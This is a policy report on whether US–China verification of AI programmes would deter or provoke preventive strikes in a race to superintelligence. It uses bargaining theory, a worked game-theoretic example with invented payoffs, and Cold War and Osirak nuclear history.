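# Verification and the incentive to strike in a race to superintelligence

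## What would states verify, and why might one strike?

In arms control, verification means judging whether a state keeps its commitments. Researchers have proposed extending it to artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China, partly out of fear that one state will build an AI system capable enough to give it power over all the others, and that a rival who sees this coming will attack first. Checking each other's programmes might reduce that fear. But a check can also show a state that its rival is on course to build such a system, and do so earlier than the state would have found out alone.

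### Superintelligence and the advantage it might bring

The race is to build *superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is less capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

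The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build better systems, which would do the research better still. This process is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and his co-authors treat it as possible and highly uncertain, and they cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. The speed matters to a rival state because an explosion could turn a lead of a few months into one that the rival can never close.

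A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all others and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly" from a weaker advantage, in which a state could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid and communications with an AI-built cyberweapon but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would overcome even the nuclear deterrent. AI might make this possible by finding the submarines and mobile launchers the deterrent depends on, or by making missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike.

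Analysts disagree about whether any of this would work. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to soon erase any lead. But a leader deciding whether to attack acts on what he believes, and Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

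(A warning about words. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. When American officials speak of "super intelligence" they therefore mean AI of every kind, including the chatbots people already use. Here the word keeps its narrower sense.)

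### What there is to check

*Monitoring* is collecting information about a rival's programme, with or without its consent. Much of it relies on *national technical means*, a Cold War arms control term for the satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools that a state owns and can use without anyone's permission. *Verification* is using the results of monitoring and agreed inspections to judge whether the rival is keeping its commitments. Unlike monitoring, it therefore requires the rival to have made a commitment.

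Proposals differ on what that commitment should be. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want states to build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them to halt the most advanced development worldwide. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of the present course. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for much less. They list transparency into data centres among several measures that would keep mutual deterrence stable, and expect states to continue competing.

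In either case, states would most obviously look at *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Barnett and Scher infer that rivals can probably see a good deal of each other's work at present, but they warn that this could change. An inspector who knew how many chips were in a building would still have to work out what they were producing. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is not easy to count. Tests of what a system can do are also imprecise and often wrong.

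Some of a country's compute may also be abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 Chinese firms would get nearly a third of their advanced compute from rented data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. New American restrictions may invalidate that forecast. If it was roughly right, a satellite survey of data centres inside China would have missed a large part of the compute available to Chinese developers.

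A more basic difficulty is that a government has to know what its own companies are doing before it can vouch for them. In September, six American technology companies signed a White House accord that asks them to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee. None of these commitments is legally enforceable. The report that IANS summarised concluded that the US government will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems for itself. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept those assurances second-hand.

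*Breakout* is a secret or sudden advance past an agreed limit. Suppose two states agree to cap the compute used in any one training run, the long computation that produces a model. One of them then starts a much larger run in an undeclared building. While the run continues, the other state has less time left to respond, even if it doesn't know about the run.

### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

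A *preventive strike* is an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. A *pre-emptive strike* is an attack by a state that believes its rival is about to attack. (Some economic models use "preemption" for deploying a technology first, which involves no attack at all.)

Fear of superintelligence mostly gives states a preventive motive to strike. A programme a year from success threatens nobody today, but a rival may expect to be helpless once the programme succeeds, and so believe it must act within the year. Hendrycks and colleagues cite examples of this reasoning from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. A pre-emptive motive requires a more immediate threat, such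 as a crisis in which one government believes the other has located its submarines and intends to act on that knowledge.

Inspections address one of the two motives better than the other. A visit to a data centre can help show how far along a programme is, but it will usually show much less about whether the host's armed forces are preparing to strike.

"Strike" covers a wide range of acts. A state could covertly tamper with a training run, for instance by corrupting its data or code so that the model comes out worse, and the victim might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. An open cyberattack that shut down a data centre would be harder to mistake. Physical sabotage would be a further escalation, and the most extreme act would be a missile or bomb attack on the data centre, which would probably kill people and which most governments would regard as an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues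 argue that rivals would meet any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, a condition they name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The acts they describe range from covert interference with training to attacks on data centres, and for this reason they would like states to build AI infrastructure far from cities.

Covert acts can still be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues describe how a clandestine cyberattack could compromise its victim without the victim knowing. The victim might then overestimate its own strength in a confrontation while the attacker was also confident, and each could go to war expecting to win.

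### Clearing a rival, or catching it

Verification can clear a rival of suspicion or show that it is about to win. The inspecting state's prior beliefs partly determine which of these affects the chance of a strike more, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that the leaders of state A will strike if they think it more likely than not that state B is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They put the chance at 30%, so with no further information they hold back. Now suppose that inspections would always reveal whether B is about to gain that advantage. There is a 70% chance that the inspectors clear B, in which case A still holds back, and a 30% chance that they find B is close, in which case A strikes. Better information has raised the chance of a strike from zero to 30%.

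If A's leaders start at 60% instead, the result reverses, and inspections lower the chance of a strike from 100% to 60%. The leaders still strike when the danger is real, but in the other 40% of cases the inspectors prevent a needless attack.

This report uses three labels that are not established terms. The *reassurance effect* occurs when verification shows that a rival is harmless, and the *exposure effect* occurs when it shows that a rival is dangerous. The *deterrence effect* occurs when a state doesn't start a dangerous project because it expects inspectors to catch it.

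The example leaves out deterrence. It treats the 30% as fixed, but a good inspection regime might lower that figure by persuading B to stay away from the project. It also assumes, unrealistically, that inspectors never err and that A can only hold back or attack.

### The position in December 2026

Estimates of when superintelligence will arrive have changed quickly. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the survey, say that many now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived. They also judge that AI systems that write code have become so important to AI engineering that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably visible. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on 22 November 2026 Wang published an essay, "Superintelligence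 is Arriving", warning against a "handover" of society to AI. These are opinions from people close to the work, and Wang's company is in the race, but they show why a government might think the matter urgent.

Diplomacy has also advanced, though less than the announcements suggest. Official US–China talks on AI resumed in May for the first time since 2024. On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents; he kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. At the end of President Xi's subsequent visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two official texts, which ChinaTechNews.com Staff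 (2026) set side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

By mid-November the incident channel was still not working. Officials were relying mostly on direct contact between senior people, according to Reuters' sources in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said the two sides would take the new dialogue forward in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent hoped for fewer misunderstandings, shared practice in testing advanced models, human judgement in control, and a direct line for serious incidents.

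The main publicly announced result was an understanding about military AI. Bessent described its scope in two ways in the same round of remarks, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version, people must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may begin without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Xi's published remark was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting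 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what they would be or give a date.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that a week later neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Even with a settled text and a way to check it, the understanding would govern how armed forces use AI and would not limit the building of superintelligence. An incident channel would not limit it either, and carries only what a government chooses to report. So far as public reporting shows, the United States and China have no agreed means of verifying anything about each other's AI programmes.

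Meanwhile the United States and China are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures without naming any. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

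### What kinds of evidence exist

No race to superintelligence has yet finished, so the evidence on whether verification would prevent a strike is indirect. Some of it is general theory about why states fight. The idea that shifts in power cause wars goes back to Thucydides, and political scientists have worked out in detail how information affects this. Some is analogy, mostly with nuclear weapons, where states made real decisions but about a different technology. Formal models derive results from assumed numbers, as the example of states A and B did on a small scale. Simulation exercises, in which people play the leaders of rival states, show how those players respond to an invented scenario.

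Much of the rest is judgement. Barnett and Scher, for example, rate the risk of war as high if states hold each other back by threatening sabotage or if the US government races for control of AI. They rate it as medium if governments continue to leave AI mostly to private companies, and low if states agree on a halt. They say these ratings come from their own analysis. Another careful analyst could rate the same scenarios differently, and there is no record of past cases that would settle who was right.

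## Does knowing more about a rival make a strike less likely?

Knowing more about a rival makes a strike less likely when the danger is that each state misjudges the other. But if one state will soon be much stronger, accurate information may only confirm the other's reason to attack now. Political scientists worked out both cases for war in general before other researchers built models of AI races.

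### War as a failed bargain

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that two states could have agreed beforehand to whatever division they reach after a war, and saved the lives and money lost in fighting. An account of why rational leaders fight therefore has to explain what stops them from agreeing first.

He illustrates this with two players who must divide 100 dollars. If they agree on a split, they keep it. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each player 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars on average to each player (half of 100, minus 20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30.

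In the general version, the whole prize is worth 1. Let p be the chance that the first state wins a war, and let c₁ and c₂ be each state's losses from the war in the same units. The first state prefers any share above p − c₁ to fighting. The second would rather concede any share below p + c₂ than fight. Fearon calls the space between these limits the *bargaining range*. Its width is the two states' combined losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

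Only one state can hold a decisive strategic advantage, so superintelligence might seem to be an exception. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war in principle, but he doubts that it often does, because states can add payments or trade concessions on other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility doesn't cause war even in principle. Fighting gives each state a chance of winning the prize but harms both. They would do better to draw lots with the same odds, and for Powell the difficulty is that they can't trust the loser to accept the result.

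Bargains can also fail because of *private information*, the things a state knows about its own strength or determination that its rival does not. If both players in the 100-dollar game are certain of winning, each values fighting at 80 dollars, and no split gives them both 80. Rational leaders with the same facts should reach the same estimate of who would win, so they can disagree like this only if one side knows something the other doesn't. Telling the rival may not help, because a weak state also has reason to claim it is strong.

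Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia refused, largely because it didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan could not correct this belief, because the Russians had no reason to accept its claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

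Verification addresses this cause of war directly, because a state that can inspect its rival does not have to rely on the rival's claims. But the Japanese case also suggests why a state might refuse inspections even when it wants its rival to know the truth.

### When both sides know the facts and still fight

Suppose a state is weak this year and will be strong next year. It promises to be generous later if its rival leaves it alone now. Once it is strong, though, it can demand more, and the rival will have to give in because it would then lose a war. Both governments can foresee this. Fearon calls such a situation a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it and no higher authority can hold it to its word.

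The declining state in Fearon's model knows its rival's strength and motives perfectly. It strikes to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. He thinks this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk a war that also had other causes, including private information.

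Powell gives a general condition for a breakdown of this kind. Two states are dividing a stream of benefits, and each could use force to secure some part of it. War follows if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁ is what the rising state could secure by force, and M₂ is what the declining state could secure, at time t or one period later. B is the value of the whole stream of benefits, and δ, a number below 1, reduces the value of later benefits. The left side measures how fast power is shifting. The right side is the *bargaining surplus*, which is what remains of B after each state receives as much as it could get by fighting. When the shift is larger than the surplus, the rising state cannot credibly offer its rival enough to make waiting worthwhile.

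Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what the two states are competing over, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 70%. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total every year from then on. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is everything this year. From next year, the rival could expect 0.56 from a war and will accept no less, which leaves the declining state 0.44 a year. A patient state prefers 0.56 every year to one year of everything followed by 0.44, so it attacks.

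A slower shift can also remove the incentive to attack. Suppose the declining state values each year 10% less than the year before. If the shift takes one year, waiting is worth an average of 0.50 a year, which is less than the 0.56 from fighting. If the same shift takes three years, and the rising state concedes everything until it is complete, waiting is worth 0.59, which is more than fighting. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous in this model partly because it would leave little time for concessions.

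An inspector's correct report that the rising state will be dominant next year changes none of these numbers. Verification solves a commitment problem only if it stops or slows the shift in power by holding the rising state to a limit. The rising state may want such a limit. Fearon points out that it can gain by giving away or restricting the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from an attack. He compares this to the older European practice of "compensation", in which governments expected a state that gained territory to let the others gain some too.

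A limit can create its own commitment problem if it weakens the state that accepts it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon says both clearly wished to avoid. The leader in an AI race might similarly refuse to halt if it thought its rivals would use the pause to catch up and then make further demands.

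Powell's model also implies that no shift in power justifies a preventive war that would destroy half the total or more, because even a rival that is sure to win later would rather leave the weaker state half than fight. This suggests that nuclear powers would not fight preventive wars, provided that a later war would be just as destructive, as the model assumes. But a state with the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could win later with little damage to itself, so it would have no reason to leave its rival anything. The case for expecting a preventive strike on a nuclear power therefore depends heavily on the strongest form of advantage, which is also the form that analysts doubt most.

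Better information can even bring a war closer. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War. In 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, the senior official at the British Foreign Office was unsure whether this was the start of a larger expansion, and Britain and France kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying Hitler. By August 1939, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, saw no way to accommodate him. Britain fought after learning more about its rival, as the exposure effect describes. Powell acknowledges that one could still blame the war on German uncertainty about Britain's resolve, but he thinks this explains little about Germany's plans for an all-out offensive in 1940.

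Researchers who apply these ideas to AI separate the same two causes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that information alone would prevent a war only if neither state would later have a reason to break its word. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, describes this commitment problem as the greater danger with superintelligence.

Governments cannot foresee how far power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states can foresee shifts in power. If doubt about superintelligence is currently keeping governments from striking, an inspection that removed that doubt could make a strike more likely.

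Powell describes another route to preventive war. Even a state that can deter its rival must keep paying for the forces that do so, and it may go to war to end that expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, though the United States did not attack. Inspections could help here, because a state that could cheaply check that its rival was keeping to a limit would need to spend less on preparing for the worst, and so would have less reason to attack.

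### Fear of being attacked first

Pre-emptive strikes raise a different problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Between states, this problem is worst when attacking first greatly improves the odds of winning. Each side then needs a better peacetime deal to keep it from attacking, so the bargaining range shrinks.

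Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how two states' fears of surprise attack might reinforce each other. A small chance that state B will attack gives state A a small reason to attack first. B knows this, which gives B a stronger reason to attack, and A knows that too. Schelling asked whether this "multiplier" could trap two rational players who both understood what was happening. According to Fearon, Powell later argued that it could not. Fearon thinks that if neither state wants to attack unless the other does, they should be able to resolve the problem by talking. He also finds no leader in July 1914 who reasoned that the advantage of striking first made war unavoidable, and he concludes that such advantages mostly make other causes of war worse.

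Mistakes make Schelling's worry more plausible. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) lists ways a general war could start without anyone planning it, including a false alarm, somebody's panic, and "a correct apprehension of the enemy's misapprehension of ours". Schelling thought the risk probably rises in a crisis, when forces are on alert and each side has reason to react quickly.

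Inspections of an AI programme could produce a crisis like this. Suppose inspectors accurately report to A that B is close to superintelligence. A now has a preventive motive to strike. B probably knows what the inspectors saw, so it may expect the strike and consider attacking A's forces first. To calm B, A would have to show that its forces were standing down, which data-centre inspections could not do.

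### A rival that decides whether to build

In the preventive-war model above, power shifts whether or not anyone wants it to, as might happen when one economy grows faster than another. Superintelligence would instead result from a decision to build it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power have come from military investments that states chose to make, and that this changes how information affects the likelihood of preventive war.

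The model predicts peace if a rival can perfectly observe a state's investment in a weapon. A state tempted to invest knows that it would provoke a preventive war before the investment paid off, so it doesn't invest. If the investment may go undetected, the state might gamble on presenting its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, so it may strike without conclusive evidence that there is any weapon to destroy.

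Perfect transparency therefore works through the deterrence effect. The threat of a strike remains, but nobody has to carry it out. Real inspectors would miss some things, which raises the question of how good they would have to be for deterrence to work.

### A worked example

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Each number is the value of an outcome to state A, where peace with a harmless rival is worth 1. If state B builds superintelligence, A gets 0.1. If A strikes, it gets 0.5 whether or not B was building superintelligence, because a strike harms A but ends the danger.

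Let q be the chance that B is about to succeed. If A holds back, it can expect 0.1 × q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 − 0.9q. Striking is better when this is less than 0.5, so A strikes if q is above 5/9, or about 56%.

If B's behaviour is fixed, perfect monitoring works as it did in the earlier, simpler example of these two states. It raises the chance of a strike from 0 to 40% if A puts the danger at 40%, but lowers it from 100% to 70% if A puts the danger at 70%.

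Monitoring makes A better off in both situations, raising its expected value from 0.64 to 0.80 when the danger is 40% and from 0.50 to 0.65 when it is 70%. An innocent B has a reason to welcome inspectors only in the second, because in the first A would not have struck anyway.

Real monitoring makes two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a report that B is building when it isn't. A *missed detection* is a failure to notice that B is building. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm in 60% of cases where B is building and in 40% of cases where it isn't. If A initially thinks there is a 40% chance that B is building, an alarm raises this to 50%, which is still too low for A to strike. If A starts at 70%, the absence of an alarm lowers this only to 61%, which is still high enough for A to strike. In both cases, A acts as it would have without inspectors.

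### When the rival chooses

B now moves first, choosing whether to run a programme or abstain. The inspectors then raise an alarm or stay quiet, and A decides whether to strike. Suppose the inspectors detect a real programme 90% of the time and raise a false alarm against an innocent B 10% of the time. On B's own scale, abstaining and being left alone is worth 1, success is worth 1.8, and being struck is worth 0.3 whether or not B ran a programme.

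B cannot always abstain from building in an *equilibrium*, which is a pair of strategies in which neither state could do better by changing only its own. If B never built, every alarm would be false. A would know this and ignore alarms, because striking a harmless rival would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.5. But B would then build, because it could do so without being struck and get 1.8.

There is, however, a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each state chooses between its options at random, with fixed odds. No government would decide on war at random, but if B cannot tell whether A's leaders will act on an alarm, it has to allow for the chance that they will. The equilibrium odds are those at which neither state prefers one of its options to the other.

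Start with B. Let s be the chance that A strikes after an alarm.

- If B abstains, there is a false alarm 10% of the time, and a strike then costs B 0.7. Abstaining is worth 1 − 0.07s.
- If B builds, there is an alarm 90% of the time, and a strike then costs B 1.5. Building is worth 1.8 − 1.35s.

These are equal when s = 0.8 ÷ 1.28, or 62.5%. If A strikes after a smaller share of alarms, B always builds. If A strikes after a larger share, B never builds, so every strike hits a rival that isn't building.

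A is undecided after an alarm only if the chance that B is building is exactly 5/9, which means five true alarms for every four false ones. If B builds with probability q, a true alarm has probability 0.9q and a false one has probability 0.1 × (1 − q). The ratio of these is 5 to 4 when q is about 12.2%.

An alarm, true or false, then occurs 19.8% of the time (0.9 × 12.2% plus 0.1 × 87.8%). A strikes on 62.5% of alarms, so the overall chance of a strike is about 12.3%.

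The same steps give the results for other inspectors:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | B builds | A strikes after an alarm | Overall chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | about 12% | 63% | about 12% |
| 99% | 1% | about 1.2% | 54% | about 1.2% |
| 60% | 40% | at least 65% | 100% | 100% |

With the worst inspectors in the table, A strikes whatever they report, as it would with no monitoring. Good monitoring prevents most strikes in this example because it deters B from building. When B's behaviour was fixed, even perfect monitoring led to a strike whenever B was guilty.

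Better inspectors reduce the number of mistaken strikes by making all strikes rarer, but they do not change the proportion that are mistaken. A strikes only when an alarm means B is at least 5/9 likely to be guilty, and B builds just often enough to keep that probability at 5/9. Four in every nine strikes therefore hit an innocent rival, whether the detection rate is 90% or 99%.

### How false alarms weaken deterrence

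B abstains from building only if building would make a strike much more likely. Missed detections reduce the difference by making a strike less likely when B builds, and false alarms reduce it by making a strike more likely when B doesn't. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compares a threat that can go off by accident to a watchdog that sometimes bites people who aren't trespassing. If a stronger threat also goes off by accident more often, there may be no level of threat worth making.

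In the example, A can deter B from building only if 1.5 times the detection rate minus 0.7 times the false-alarm rate is more than 0.8. With no false alarms, a detection rate of 54% is enough. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, the detection rate must be above 72%. The inspectors in the bottom row of the table don't meet this condition. Even if A struck on every alarm and only on alarms, B would get 0.90 from building and 0.72 from abstaining. The inspectors could meet the condition with the same detection rate if they cut their false-alarm rate to below about 14%.

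This affects how much evidence inspectors should require before they report a suspected programme. An agency that reports every suspicious sign will catch more real programmes, but past a certain point the additional false alarms make an innocent rival see little benefit in complying, since it may be accused anyway.

### A second equilibrium

Even with the best inspectors in the table, the two states can end up in a worse equilibrium than the mixed one. If A is convinced that B will build whatever happens, it dismisses a quiet report as a missed detection and strikes anyway. B knows the strike is coming and gets 0.3 whether or not it builds, so it has no reason to abstain. If B does build, A's belief is correct. Neither state can do better by changing its behaviour alone, but A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3, compared with about 0.89 and 0.96 in the mixed equilibrium with 90% detection.

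Perfect monitoring would rule this out. A quiet report would prove that B had abstained, so A would hold back, and B would abstain to get that report. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in observation can destroy such an arrangement, because the player who moves first loses the benefit of committing. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if players never randomize. If they can, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the outcome under perfect observation when errors are small. The example's results at 99% detection fit both findings, since with the same inspectors a strike can be either very rare or certain, depending on which equilibrium the players reach.

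The equilibrium two governments would reach depends on what each expects of the other, and the example does not determine those expectations. A government that has decided its rival will cheat under any agreement is already close to the worse equilibrium. Better inspectors would not help unless that government was also willing to believe a report that found no cheating.

### The assumptions behind these results

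The worse equilibrium depends on a strike leaving B with exactly the same value, 0.3, whether B is innocent or guilty. If a guilty B were left with 0.2 because it had wasted money on the programme, a B that expected a strike would abstain to save the money. A would have no reason to strike a rival certain to abstain, so with good inspectors only the mixed equilibrium would remain. A state could try to create this gap between innocent and guilty by aiming any attack so narrowly that an innocent country would lose little.

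The value B places on success matters even more. A value of 1.8 makes success tempting but not overwhelming. If B valued success at more than 6.6, inspectors with 90% detection and 10% false alarms could not deter it, even if A struck on every alarm. With 99% detection and 1% false alarms, the limit is close to 70. Leaders who expected superintelligence to give them lasting control over everyone else might value success very highly, and inspectors would then have to be close to perfect to deter them.

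A's willingness to strike is also an assumption. If a strike were worth 0.7 to A instead of 0.5, perhaps because sabotage had become easier, B would build only about 5% of the time and the chance of a strike would fall from 12% to about 9%. However, two-thirds of those strikes would hit an innocent rival. If A expected nuclear retaliation and valued a strike at less than 0.1, it would never attack, so B would not be deterred even if inspectors reported everything they saw.

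The example also assumes that each state acts as a single person. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in office. B's government might also be unable to stop a company from building, and the threat of a strike would then be aimed at people who don't make the decision. The example also gives B no way to mislead the inspectors, although a state that wanted to build would try.

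Finally, A revises its estimate of the danger by exactly the right amount after each report. Fearon found reason to doubt that leaders do this. If they did, a rival's refusal to back down in a crisis should sometimes have persuaded them that the rival was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in the diplomatic records, though leaders very often changed their minds about how willing a rival was to fight. An inspector's report is more direct evidence than a rival's stubbornness, and leaders might take it more seriously.

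## What happened when states could see a rival's weapons programme?

Governments have watched each other's nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and have sometimes attacked them. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The first was in 1942, when British commandos tried to destroy a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, a material used in some reactors. In other cases leaders planned attacks but did not carry them out. Unlike the states in the worked example, these governments had only partial evidence, and had other reasons to want or avoid a war.

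### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets were building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. American U-2 spy planes had found few missile sites, but they had photographed too little Soviet territory to rule out others, and the flights ended in May 1960 when the Soviets shot one down.

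The first American reconnaissance satellites, code-named Corona, photographed the ground from orbit and dropped the film back to earth. The first 12 attempts failed, according to *Satellites, Spy*, and the programme began to work in August 1960. Early Soviet intercontinental missiles were so large that they had to travel by rail, so analysts knew roughly where to look. In June 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. By September, largely because of Corona, it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the true number was probably four.

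Satellite reconnaissance during the Cold War is the clearest historical example of the reassurance effect. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites ended the shortage of intelligence both superpowers had faced early in the Cold War. American leaders no longer had to fear a sudden attack by hundreds of missiles. But it is hard to show that the photographs prevented a war, because there is little sign that Kennedy would have attacked without them. The arms race also continued, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

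The same evidence made the Soviet Union look vulnerable. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a plan for a small group of bombers to make a surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces. The plan could work only if those forces were few and the Americans knew where they were. Kennedy didn't adopt it.

In October his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead, and Soviet leaders learned from it that their bluff had failed. A year later they were secretly putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think they did so partly to make up for the weakness Gilpatric had exposed. Showing that a rival is weaker than feared can therefore give it a reason to take risks, if it had relied on others believing it was strong.

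### China's first bomb

In the early 1960s American officials expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. Fuhrmann records that the options Kennedy considered for stopping the Chinese programme included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

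In August 1964, new satellite photographs convinced American analysts that a facility at Lop Nor, in western China, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. In mid-September President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, though they remained willing to discuss joint action with the Soviet Union. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

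The United States foresaw the danger from China's weapons programme, had the means to attack it, and chose not to. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the expected military burden of an attack. A State Department study from earlier in 1964 also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change little while the American one was so much larger. In Powell's model of preventive war, a small shift in power gives the declining state little reason to fight. Leaders who believed that a rival's superintelligence would defeat their nuclear deterrent would expect a far larger shift, so American restraint in 1964 may be a poor guide to how they would react.

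The analysts also misjudged when China would test a bomb, even though the photographs had given them an accurate view of part of the programme. They thought a test in 1964 was unlikely because they believed China lacked the material for a bomb. They had expected China to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant that they thought was not yet working.

### Israel's attack on Osirak

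On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful purposes. The reactor was under the *safeguards* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that uses accounts and inspections to check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Fuhrmann notes that the safeguards should have made military use of the reactor difficult.

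Israel feared an Iraqi bomb whether or not inspectors caught Iraq in a breach. The two countries had fought each other in 1948 and 1973, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said after the raid that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs". The commitment problem applied here too, because inspectors could check what Iraq was doing with its nuclear material in 1981 but not what Saddam would do once he had a working reactor and several more years.

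Israel's knowledge of the construction schedule probably did affect the date of the attack. Israeli officials expected the reactor to start operating within months, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, which made further delay riskier. They had been considering an attack since at least 1977, when they proposed joint strikes to Iran, and Iranian aircraft had slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980.

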